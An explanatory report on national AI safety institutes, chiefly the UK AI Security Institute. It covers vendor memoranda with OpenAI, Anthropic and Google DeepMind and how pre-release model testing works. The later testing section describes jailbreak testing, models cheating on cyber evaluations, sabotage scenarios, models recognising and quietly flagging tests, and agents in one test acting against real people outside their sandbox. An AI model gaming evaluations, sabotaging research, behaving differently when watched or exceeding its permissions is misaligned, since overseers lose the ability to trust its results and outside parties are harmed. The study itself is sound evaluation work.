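# National AI safety institutes as testers of the AI models that vendors supply to their countries

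## What is a national AI safety institute, and what does a vendor supply to a country?

A national AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests the most advanced AI models. Its staff try to find out what a model can do, where it fails and how easily someone could misuse it. They report their findings to ministers, other governments and often the company that built the model. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and others followed.

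Over the same years, the companies that make these models, or the chips they run on, have started supplying governments. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have signed agreements that bring models, computing infrastructure or both into public services and national networks. Such an agreement is a sovereign partnership when the signatories present it as building national capability. The host country is the country that receives the model, and the home government is the government of the vendor's own country, usually the United States.

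In many host countries, the same government therefore includes both a customer for a company's model and an institute that could test it. Whether the customer's contract helps the institute depends on what the institute may ask for and exactly what the vendor delivers.

### How the first institute arose

In early November 2023, the British government brought ministers and AI companies to Bletchley Park for the first global summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration at the summit. Eleven countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Their agreement was voluntary, and the UK institute still works on a voluntary basis.

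The institute opened on 2 November. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* explained that it was a permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team then about four months into its work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

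The paper set out four areas of evaluation. Testers would measure whether a model makes it easier to carry out a cyber-attack or acquire a weapon. They would study effects on society, such as manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination. They would attack the model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. They would also look for abilities that could let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

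The department gave this work to a state body for two reasons. Most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, because judging whether a chatbot's advice on a weapon would work requires knowing how the weapon works.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives an example of the daily work. In a government building on Parliament Square, four experts tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making weaponized anthrax. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm of their own. Testers who do this learn how much effort it takes to get past the refusal, which an ordinary user would not.

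The founding paper also stated that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its main task has stayed the same. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, describes it as testing new types of model before and after release. The institute's powers have not changed either. In November 2026 a committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release. The report counts the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

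### A new name and a new department

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

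Kyle also said, in a statement on the UK Parliament website, that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. This only partly matches the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate. The change matters more for a chatbot on a public website than for a model in a laboratory, because a benefits assistant could well treat two claimants differently but is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

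The institute has since changed departments too. In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute from the start, and shared out its functions. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and its AI Security Institute page on the government website gives the Cabinet Office as its parent. (Some older pages still name the science department.)

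Responsibility for AI strategy and for the adoption of AI across the public sector also made the same move, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. One department now both promotes the use of AI in government and houses the government's testers. That could give the testers easier access to the systems officials are buying, but it could also put them under pressure not to delay a purchase. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, went instead to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

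### The other institutes and their network

Other governments set up their institutes differently. The approximate staff counts below come from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

| Body | Founded | Legal status | Staff, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Part of the Cabinet Office; not a regulator | about 200 |
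| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2023 | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | about 60 |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Part of the European Commission, which also has charge of the EU's AI law | about 60 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Joint body of 12 ministries and agencies and 5 related organisations | about 30, including part-time staff |

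These bodies differ more than the numbers show. The UK institute sits inside one department, so the same organisation can settle both policy and technical questions. Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) show that it answers to a council led by the Cabinet Office and that its secretariat sits inside the IPA, a public technology agency. In the status report, its staff describe a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information rules, which makes it hard to respond quickly. They also say that limits on civil-service conditions hamper recruitment. The Japanese cabinet decided in December 2025 to roughly double the institute's headcount.

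Not every institute spends most of its time testing companies' models. Much of the Japanese institute's output is guides for businesses, work on international standards and an open-source tool that companies can use to evaluate their own systems. According to its report, it will start to build an environment for third-party evaluation of AI. A country can therefore have a safety institute and still lack a team able to examine a frontier model independently.

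The institutes meet in a network founded in November 2024, on the initiative of the United States, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego that NIST says CAISI hosted, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treats the renaming as part of a wider trend. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

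The network's members mostly work on testing methods. They have run joint test exercises, including one on evaluating models across languages. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they presented a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. A small institute can use all of this work, but it still needs a vendor's permission to apply the methods to an unreleased model.

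### What vendors supply

What a host country receives falls roughly into four kinds, and a single agreement can combine several of them.

The simplest thing a vendor supplies to a country is a hosted assistant for public services. The vendor runs the model on servers that it controls or rents, and a government website or app sends it the public's questions. One example is the assistant that Anthropic has been developing with the British government for GOV.UK. The vendor keeps the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. The government supplies instructions, documents and connections to its own services.

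A vendor may also adapt its chatbot to a country's language, culture and law. OpenAI does this as part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme it launched in May 2025 that aims for ten national or regional projects in its first phase (OpenAI, 2025). The company offers partner countries a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens, intended for health care, education and public services. In February 2026 it added principles for this kind of localisation.

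The same programme offers data centres inside the partner country. It belongs to Stargate, the infrastructure project that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi is one of the project's foreign sites. OpenAI says local data centres support a country's data sovereignty and make customisation easier. Partner countries are also to help finance a national start-up fund and invest in Stargate. A data centre on national soil does not by itself give the host government any right to inspect the model that runs there, and the model's parameters may remain a foreign company's trade secret.

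OpenAI makes the offer "in coordination with the US government", so that government is involved in these partnerships from the start. In the launch announcement, OpenAI also promises to keep investing in its own security and safety controls, but it does not offer to let a partner country's institute test the model.

The remaining kind of supply starts from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, uses "sovereign AI" to mean a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. It sells chips and software to governments and national companies for that purpose, and publishes the Nemotron family of open-weight models, which these customers can train further on local data. The host country or a local firm adapts the model, and Nvidia may never see the result.

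An institute can test an open-weight model without the vendor's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A country that builds on downloaded weights may therefore be using a model capable enough to need testing.

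### Use, information and two kinds of testing

Partnership announcements often leave unclear which activity "access" or "collaboration on safety" refers to. Suppose a ministry plans to put a vendor's chatbot on its benefits website, in the national language and connected to the ministry's case files. The government could deal with the vendor in four different ways, and only one would show how that chatbot behaves.

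A vendor might let the government use a new model early. Vendors sometimes give chosen organisations early or wider use of a restricted model, usually so that those organisations can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. This is commonly called trusted access. A bank or cyber-defence agency with trusted access learns a good deal about its own software. It may also come across faults in the model, but nobody has asked it to look for them, and deliberately trying to break the safeguards may breach the terms of use.

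An institute might instead receive information, such as a briefing before a launch, the vendor's own test results or a report of an incident. The UK institute's founding paper anticipated voluntary channels for this. This information can be valuable because the vendor knows things about training and incidents that no outside test would uncover. But the vendor chooses what to share, and the institute often cannot check it. A memorandum, a written statement of intent that usually has no legal force, may cover information sharing and research cooperation without committing the vendor to a test. The Japanese institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. Five months later, its status report still described cooperation with companies on safety assessments as something Japan "needs to explore".

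An institute goes further when it tests the general model, which the vendor releases to all its customers without adapting it for a particular country. Testing access is the permission and technical means to evaluate the model, and it can range from an ordinary user account to inspection of the model's internals. Pre-release testing takes place before customers get the model. In a House of Lords debate that appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a British minister said that the UK institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch.

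These results apply only partly to the benefits chatbot. If the general model can write working attack code, a chatbot built on it probably has the same underlying ability. The general model's safeguards are less certain to carry over, since a filter that catches a dangerous request in English may miss it in another language. Testing the general model also cannot show whether the chatbot misreads the country's benefit rules, because those rules were not part of the test.

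To learn that, someone has to test the national version, meaning the model as adapted, configured and served for one country or its government. The Singapore institute has described the same problem in general terms as the difference between testing a model and testing the whole system around it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Singapore institute's advice. Evaluators should work out which risks matter in the particular use, build a realistic test environment and collect data that represent real users. They should score both the outcome and how the system reached it, and combine automatic checks with human judgement.

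To test the benefits chatbot, the testers would need the ministry's instructions to the model, the documents it draws on, the tools it can operate and the filters in front of it. They would need the agreement of both the ministry and the vendor. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the ministry or the vendor changed something, and with a hosted model this can happen without any visible sign on the website.

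## What do the UK's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic promise about testing?

The British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 13 February 2025 and another with OpenAI on 21 July 2025. Both cover the use of the company's models in public services and include a passage on the UK institute. Neither company promises in its memorandum to let the institute test a model, before or after release. When the memorandums were signed, the institute was already testing models under voluntary arrangements that go back to 2023.

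### Anthropic, February 2025

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has three short sections, on the potential of AI, current joint work and possible future work. The possible future work includes scientific research, help for start-ups and use of Anthropic's Economic Index, a dataset on how people use the company's models. Peter Kyle signed for the government and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, for Anthropic.

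One sentence mentions the institute. Through Anthropic's partnership with the institute, the company and the science department "will continue their research collaboration" on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. They will also work together to reduce those risks.

The parties firmly promise, with the word "will", only to continue their collaboration. The value of that promise depends on what the collaboration already involved, which the memorandum does not describe. Research to understand capabilities could mean weeks of tests on an unreleased model or a joint paper about a model that anyone can buy. The words "test" and "evaluate" do not appear in the memorandum, though Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep working closely with the institute to "research and evaluate AI capabilities and potential security risks".

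The same section covers the plan to use AI tools to help people find government information online. The parties want to develop best practices for responsible deployment, and the government will prioritise public needs, privacy and trust. Testing the finished assistant would fit under those best practices, but the parties did not say who would test it and gave the institute no role in this half of the work. Since the July 2026 reorganisation, the two halves have also belonged to different departments.

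### OpenAI, July 2025

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the institute appears in the last of four sections, under "technical information exchange". OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand capabilities and security risks better and to reduce the risks. Everything more specific follows the word "may". The collaboration "may include expanding the existing partnership" between OpenAI and the institute, and the parties list what that could involve:

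- a new technical information sharing programme
- work to deepen knowledge across government of what models can do and what risks they bring
- possible joint research on safety
- joint development of safeguards that protect the public.

Under an information sharing programme, OpenAI could tell the institute which dangerous abilities its staff had found in a new model, and the institute could plan its tests around them. But the programme could also consist entirely of briefings. OpenAI (2025) described all the main terms, including information sharing, as "non-binding commitments to explore".

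Two other passages come close to testing. Under the infrastructure section, the parties may work to strengthen the UK's capabilities in "training, evaluating, and deploying next-generation models". This concerns national capacity and does not tie evaluation to OpenAI's own models. Under the adoption section, they may explore how to deploy AI in the public sector "in line with the UK's safety standards and guidelines". This is the closest either memorandum comes to checking a chatbot in actual use, but it does not specify which standards apply or who checks.

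That gap already mattered in July 2025, because the government was using OpenAI's models. According to the company's announcement, they powered a chatbot that gives small businesses advice from GOV.UK, and several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI assistants for civil servants. One of those tools, Consult, sorts the public's responses to government consultations, which OpenAI says takes it minutes instead of the weeks officials need. If Consult consistently misfiled one kind of objection, ministers would be misinformed about public opinion. Under the memorandum, nobody is responsible for checking for that kind of fault.

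### What is missing from both

Neither memorandum names a model, sets a date by which the institute must receive one, or covers technical access, such as whether testers may switch off a model's filters. The memoranda give the institute no right to publish its findings and place no duty on the companies to fix a fault or delay a launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the lack of such a duty in its November 2026 report. It said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone acts when a public body's safety assessment differs from the company's.

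Both memoranda have the same legal clause, which makes them "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The government therefore could not go to court if a company stopped cooperating. The memoranda also do not affect future procurement decisions. The government stayed free to buy a company's models or not, but it did not make its purchases depend on access for the institute.

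The reference to "any binding agreements" leaves room for a separate, binding contract, and the institute and a company might well have one on access and confidentiality. The April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes, which a minister described to the UK Parliament, is weak evidence of such contracts. The two bodies agreed to share information in accordance with national laws "and contracts". That wording does not show what any such contract contains, or whether OpenAI or Anthropic had signed one.

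In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. The memoranda are therefore weaker evidence of what the institute received than of what the companies were willing to promise in public.

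### Where the institute's access came from

The first public commitment came on 12 June 2023, before the institute existed, when the prime minister, Sunak (2023), announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Because of the "or", a company could meet this commitment by giving priority access to a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what kind of data the companies had pledged to share.

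The Bletchley Park summit that November produced a second commitment, which British officials described in several ways. The most careful description is the chair's statement on the testing session, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The session's participants included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of working together on tests of the next generation of models and acknowledged that such tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but no company committed to handing over a model to a particular institute.

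The statement also gave home governments the leading role. They were to make sure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models "developed within their countries". For OpenAI and Anthropic, that means the US government. Governments would plan to share the results with countries where the model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. Those countries remained responsible for protecting their citizens, but the participants gave them no right to the model itself.

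Other British accounts of the summit went further. In the chair's summary, the UK government reported that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of new models before release. A minister then told Parliament that the UK welcomed the companies' commitments to work with the institute to allow testing before deployment. The companies may have given firmer assurances in private, but the testing statement is worded more like a shared opinion about what should happen than a promise.

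Within months it was clear that not every company read the summit agreement as a promise. The Commons science committee published its final report of that Parliament in May 2024, as Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* records. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee found that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to access some developers' models for the pre-release tests that were meant to be a focus of its work. The MPs regarded refusing access as a breach of the summit agreement and asked the next government to name any developer that had done so. In the same month, the institute published its first technical results, from tests on models that were already public.

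Things had improved by November 2024, when officials said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). They said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". Some of the 16 were probably public models, given what the institute had tested that April, so the number is a poor guide to how much early access it had. The officials' account does show that the institute had a working relationship with Anthropic at least three months before its memorandum with that company, and had tested an OpenAI model at least eight months before its memorandum with OpenAI.

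Google DeepMind has worked with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025).

### Firmer wording in Washington and from Google DeepMind

The British government could have asked for more, because both companies had already agreed to more in the United States. On 29 August 2024 the American institute, now CAISI, announced a memorandum with each company. The agreements would give the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The American institute also planned to work closely with the UK institute in giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, so the British testers had an indirect part in the American agreements as well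 as their own dealings with the companies.

The American memoranda were no more enforceable than the British ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as "non-legally binding". But they were agreements about testing that the companies made directly with the testing body, whereas the British memoranda were about economic opportunity and each included a paragraph on the UK institute.

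The UK got firmer wording from Google DeepMind ten months after the Anthropic deal. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, the company agrees to provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models", without qualifying the commitment with "may". The parties also set a term of 36 months, which runs to about the end of 2028, and list the information Google DeepMind will exchange with the institute, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. But they did not define "priority" or mention release dates, and the access is tied to joint research, so it does not clearly cover a test before every launch.

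A second memorandum, directly between Google DeepMind and the institute, covers research. Isaac and Larter, writing for the company, list shared access to "our proprietary models, data and ideas". The AI Security Institute's web notice, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions sharing data and ideas but not models. Both include joint publications. The first research subjects are ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning and the effect of AI on the economy. The company also lists the effect of models on users' wellbeing.

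| Agreement | Terms on access to models | Access before release | Duration | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI, August 2024 | Access to "major new models" | Yes, and after release | No term in NIST's announcement | No |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | None; existing research collaboration continues | No mention | No term | No |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | None; partnership "may" expand | No mention | No term | No |
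| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" | No mention | 36 months | No |

The Google DeepMind memorandum has the same gap on public services as the other two. The company will seek to develop a version of Gemini, its main model, that is based on England's national curriculum and is to meet "government expectations for safety in education". This would be a fully national version, and children would use it. The parties gave the institute no role in checking it. In February 2026 a minister said that work on many of the memorandum's commitments was still in its early phases, according to Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026).

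### Vague terms and dependence

The OpenAI memorandum drew criticism within days. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "very thin on detail" and asked which public data OpenAI could use for training. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* noted that the deal had no metrics "or indeed any way to judge success". A spokesperson for the science department replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets and that any later purchase would go through the usual process. Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025) records that Narayan repeated the point about data that September and added that the memorandum did not commit the government to any spending.

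Those replies address the worry about data. They do less to answer the complaint about vagueness, because the deals commit nobody to anything, as the critics had said. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In an answer reproduced by Westminster Brief, Narayan, the minister, named none and pointed instead to the published texts, the GOV.UK assistant and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice. Narayan also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each addressed dozens of vulnerabilities with the institute's help before releasing their models. This is the most substantial part of the reply, but it concerns testing, for which the memoranda set no deliverables.

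Other critics objected to the word "sovereign". The OpenAI memorandum is meant to support the goal of building "sovereign AI in the UK", but Byline Times (2025) complained that it does not explain how handing key digital infrastructure to an American company would do so. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, argues that such deals lock a few companies' technology into public institutions, strengthen those companies' hold on the market and may put them beyond the reach of regulators. A government that relies on a supplier in several departments will find it harder to switch if the supplier performs poorly or, presumably, if it stops cooperating with the institute.

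Kirkwood also objects to the clause on the institute, arguing that OpenAI's information about capabilities and risks will keep officials busy with "bogus debates about existential risk" and away from the harm that automated decisions do. The claim that this information will feed bogus debates is hard to reconcile with the vulnerabilities Narayan described, which the companies thought real enough to fix. The concern about automated decisions is stronger. The OpenAI memorandum names justice, defence and education as areas for joint work, and biased or mistaken decisions are an obvious risk in at least justice and education. The clause on the institute refers to capabilities and security risks, which do not obviously include such decisions.

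Ministers have mostly responded to concerns about dependence by saying that the companies are investing in Britain. In March 2026, the government was asked how many of its AI memoranda were with companies based in the UK. It listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic, and said that all five have "significant office presence or headquarters" in the country, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Offices bring jobs and research, but they do not change which government has legal authority over an American parent company.

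### What the memoranda added

In June 2026 a questioner in Parliament called the reliance on American companies a "critical vulnerability for national security". According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that developers respect the institute very much and that this "is why it has early access". The government thus attributes the access to the institute's reputation, which fits the dates, since the access preceded the agreements.

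The Anthropic memorandum added a public statement, bearing the names of a minister and a chief executive, that existing work would continue. The statement has some value because MPs and journalists can quote it if the work stops. The OpenAI memorandum added a possible information programme, which Narayan did not list among the results in March 2026. Only Google DeepMind put access to models in writing, and by then it had been giving the institute models to test for two years.

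In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The memorandum, then 19 months old, did not require Anthropic to share the model. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister said that the institute still had a strong relationship with Anthropic and "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

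## How does the UK institute test a company's model before release?

A pre-release test begins when a company offers the institute a version of a model that customers cannot yet use. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, describes the steps that follow. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both from 12 September 2025, add much of the remaining detail. The two company accounts describe different tests, and the institute called parts of its scheme a work in progress, so any one model may not have gone through every step.

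### Preparing the test

The institute mostly chooses models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones. It judges this partly by the computing power used in training, although it concedes that this measure could miss a risky model. The company then has to agree, and in practice its home government may also influence the decision. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute, but it dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

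The testers do much of their work before they have the model. They write a plan for their experiments and a draft of the report, and research directors and outside advisers review both. The plan states the tasks, the scoring, the people or older models to compare the results with, and the kind of claim the results might support. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder to pick out only the striking results afterwards. The testers leave the final prompts and settings open because they can tune these only once they have the model.

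Both sides have secrets to protect. Because the company is handing over an unreleased product, the institute assigns a separate code name to each company and each test, and shares information only with listed staff who need it. The institute wants a guarantee that the company will not record the tests as they run, because a company that kept the questions could train its next model to pass them. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential for the same reason, as the trade association techUK (2024) explained.

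The institute and the companies have published little about their testing agreements. Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with the American and British institutes without giving their terms.

### What the testers can see

How much a test can show depends heavily on how much access the company gives the testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its responses. Grey-box access adds partial information about how the model works, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it as they choose.

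Ordinary queries to a finished product show what a customer would get, but they are a poor guide to what the model can do, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. Usage limits may also stop testers from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics.

For that reason the institute asks for a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can measure the model's ability directly on this version and then see how much of that ability the safeguards block. In 2024 the institute also wanted to switch individual safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not.

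If documentation of the safeguards shows which requests a filter should block and where the company already suspects a weakness, testers can focus a short test on the doubtful areas. But Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot verify what a company tells them about its model.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model could not do a task or chose not to, and may find mentions of possibly being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the institute could read the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

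The main argument for inspecting a model's internals is that its written reasoning can leave things out. Anthropic itself inspected the internals of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one underlying model. Its *System Card* (2026), published with their release in June, reports that the model did not always put into words its awareness that it was being tested. A tester with only the written reasoning would miss some cases of this awareness.

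| What testers receive | OpenAI's account, September 2025 | Anthropic's account, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with safeguards removed | Helpful-only versions; selected protections switched off | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguards still in development | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation | Internal policy on biological misuse; details of safeguard design | Safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules |
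| Written reasoning | That of the models that monitor for misuse | Not listed |
| Live scores from the filters | Not listed | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Not listed | Not listed |
| Inspection of internals | Not listed | Not listed |

The institute confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had provided the "in-depth model access" it needed. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, most of this is generous black-box access, though the live filter scores count as grey-box. Neither company described anything close to white-box access or listed the fine-tuning that the institute had asked for a year earlier.

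Even so, the testers had advantages that no criminal would have. For example, OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that they could keep trying. The company points out that some of the failures they found would be much harder for an outsider to reach. That is a fair reason not to read too much into a single weakness, although an outsider also has months to look for one.

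Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. Someone with grey-box access may be able to work out trade secrets such as a model's size, and a leaked record of weak points would help attackers. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank whose project had Google's support, weighs depth of access against these risks and proposes shared tiers of access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site.

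### How long they have

In 2024 the institute planned to test a model more intensively if early results were worrying. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If they showed a worrying jump in ability, experts would spend another week or two testing the model by hand. The most serious cases would get several more weeks of testing by full teams of specialists, sometimes including studies of human volunteers. A model that went through all three stages could therefore take more than a month to test.

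At least one real test was far shorter. According to Charnock and colleagues, the institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough time for automated tests, but by the institute's own estimate it leaves little time to check and write up the results. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less tend to find the obvious problems and have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. The institute makes up for some of this by preparing in advance, but it cannot prepare for abilities it does not expect.

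Work on safeguards has run for much longer. The institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI says it deliberately did not tie the work to one launch. Anthropic describes daily contact during critical phases. Testers can study a company's filters for months because the company can carry them over from one model to the next, but testers cannot measure a new model's abilities until it is nearly finished.

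### What they test for

In cyber tests, the institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises. It hides a piece of text in a computer system, and the model must break in to find it. A computer can score the result, and testers can divide a hard exercise into stages to see how far a model gets. The institute has also built larger simulations in which a model must carry out a whole attack in many steps.

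A model may score better on these exercises simply because testers let it work for longer. The institute reported in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changed both models' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag is weak evidence of ability until someone has checked how the model got it.

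For **biological and chemical misuse**, testers start with large sets of questions. Another AI model grades the answers against marking schemes written by specialists, and the institute adjusts the grader to agree with human experts. These tests are cheap and cover many topics, but they don't resemble how people use a chatbot, and the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Specialists therefore also question the model at length, either on one step of a scenario or with a broad goal. The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare volunteers using the model with volunteers using existing tools such as internet search. The tasks in these studies must be harmless but resemble dangerous ones, and the studies are too slow to run for every risk.

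One measure of a model's **safeguards** is how long expert testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the protections, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A longer time means stronger protection, though every system the institute had tested by the time of the report was still vulnerable to some bypass. With OpenAI, the testers examined both single answers and the whole product, which can reveal a gap between the product's parts that a test of the model alone would miss.

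The hardest tests concern how the model itself behaves. The institute explains in *Investigating models for misalignment* that testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, not only whether it can. Souly and colleagues had each model act as a research assistant inside an AI company, with safety research to do and chances to do it badly on purpose. A second AI model played the human colleagues and simulated the computer system's responses. The testers varied the purpose and method of the research, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research was meant to change the model itself or a different one. An automated grader checked for sabotage. Human reviewers then read a sample of the cases it had flagged and judged every one a false alarm.

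A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Souly and colleagues checked how realistic their simulation was. They showed the models records of the institute's own everyday sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, alongside simulated sessions on similar tasks. The most accurate model told them apart 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as simulations more easily. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of not being caught, and that testing it on any realistic number of scenarios could not rule this out.

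### The test software

The institute writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework it built and made freely available in April 2024. Inspect sends tasks to the model, handles long conversations, gives the model tools such as a command line, and grades the answers. Because the tests share a framework, testers can rerun earlier tests on a new model and compare its scores with those of older models.

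The institute has since released more tools for use with Inspect. One set builds sandboxes, which are closed computer environments for models that act on their own. Inspect Scout helps testers search the records of what a model did, and optstop saves computing power by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. In June 2026 the institute published a playbook describing five layers of its test system, which it offers to other organisations as a pattern for "building their own AISI". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes already use Inspect. A smaller country can therefore start with working software, though it still has to find its own specialists.

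The sandboxes used to contain models during testing can fail. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and in October it described changes to make its test environment more secure. As models get better at acting on their own, testers have to put more of their effort into containing them.

### From findings to the public record

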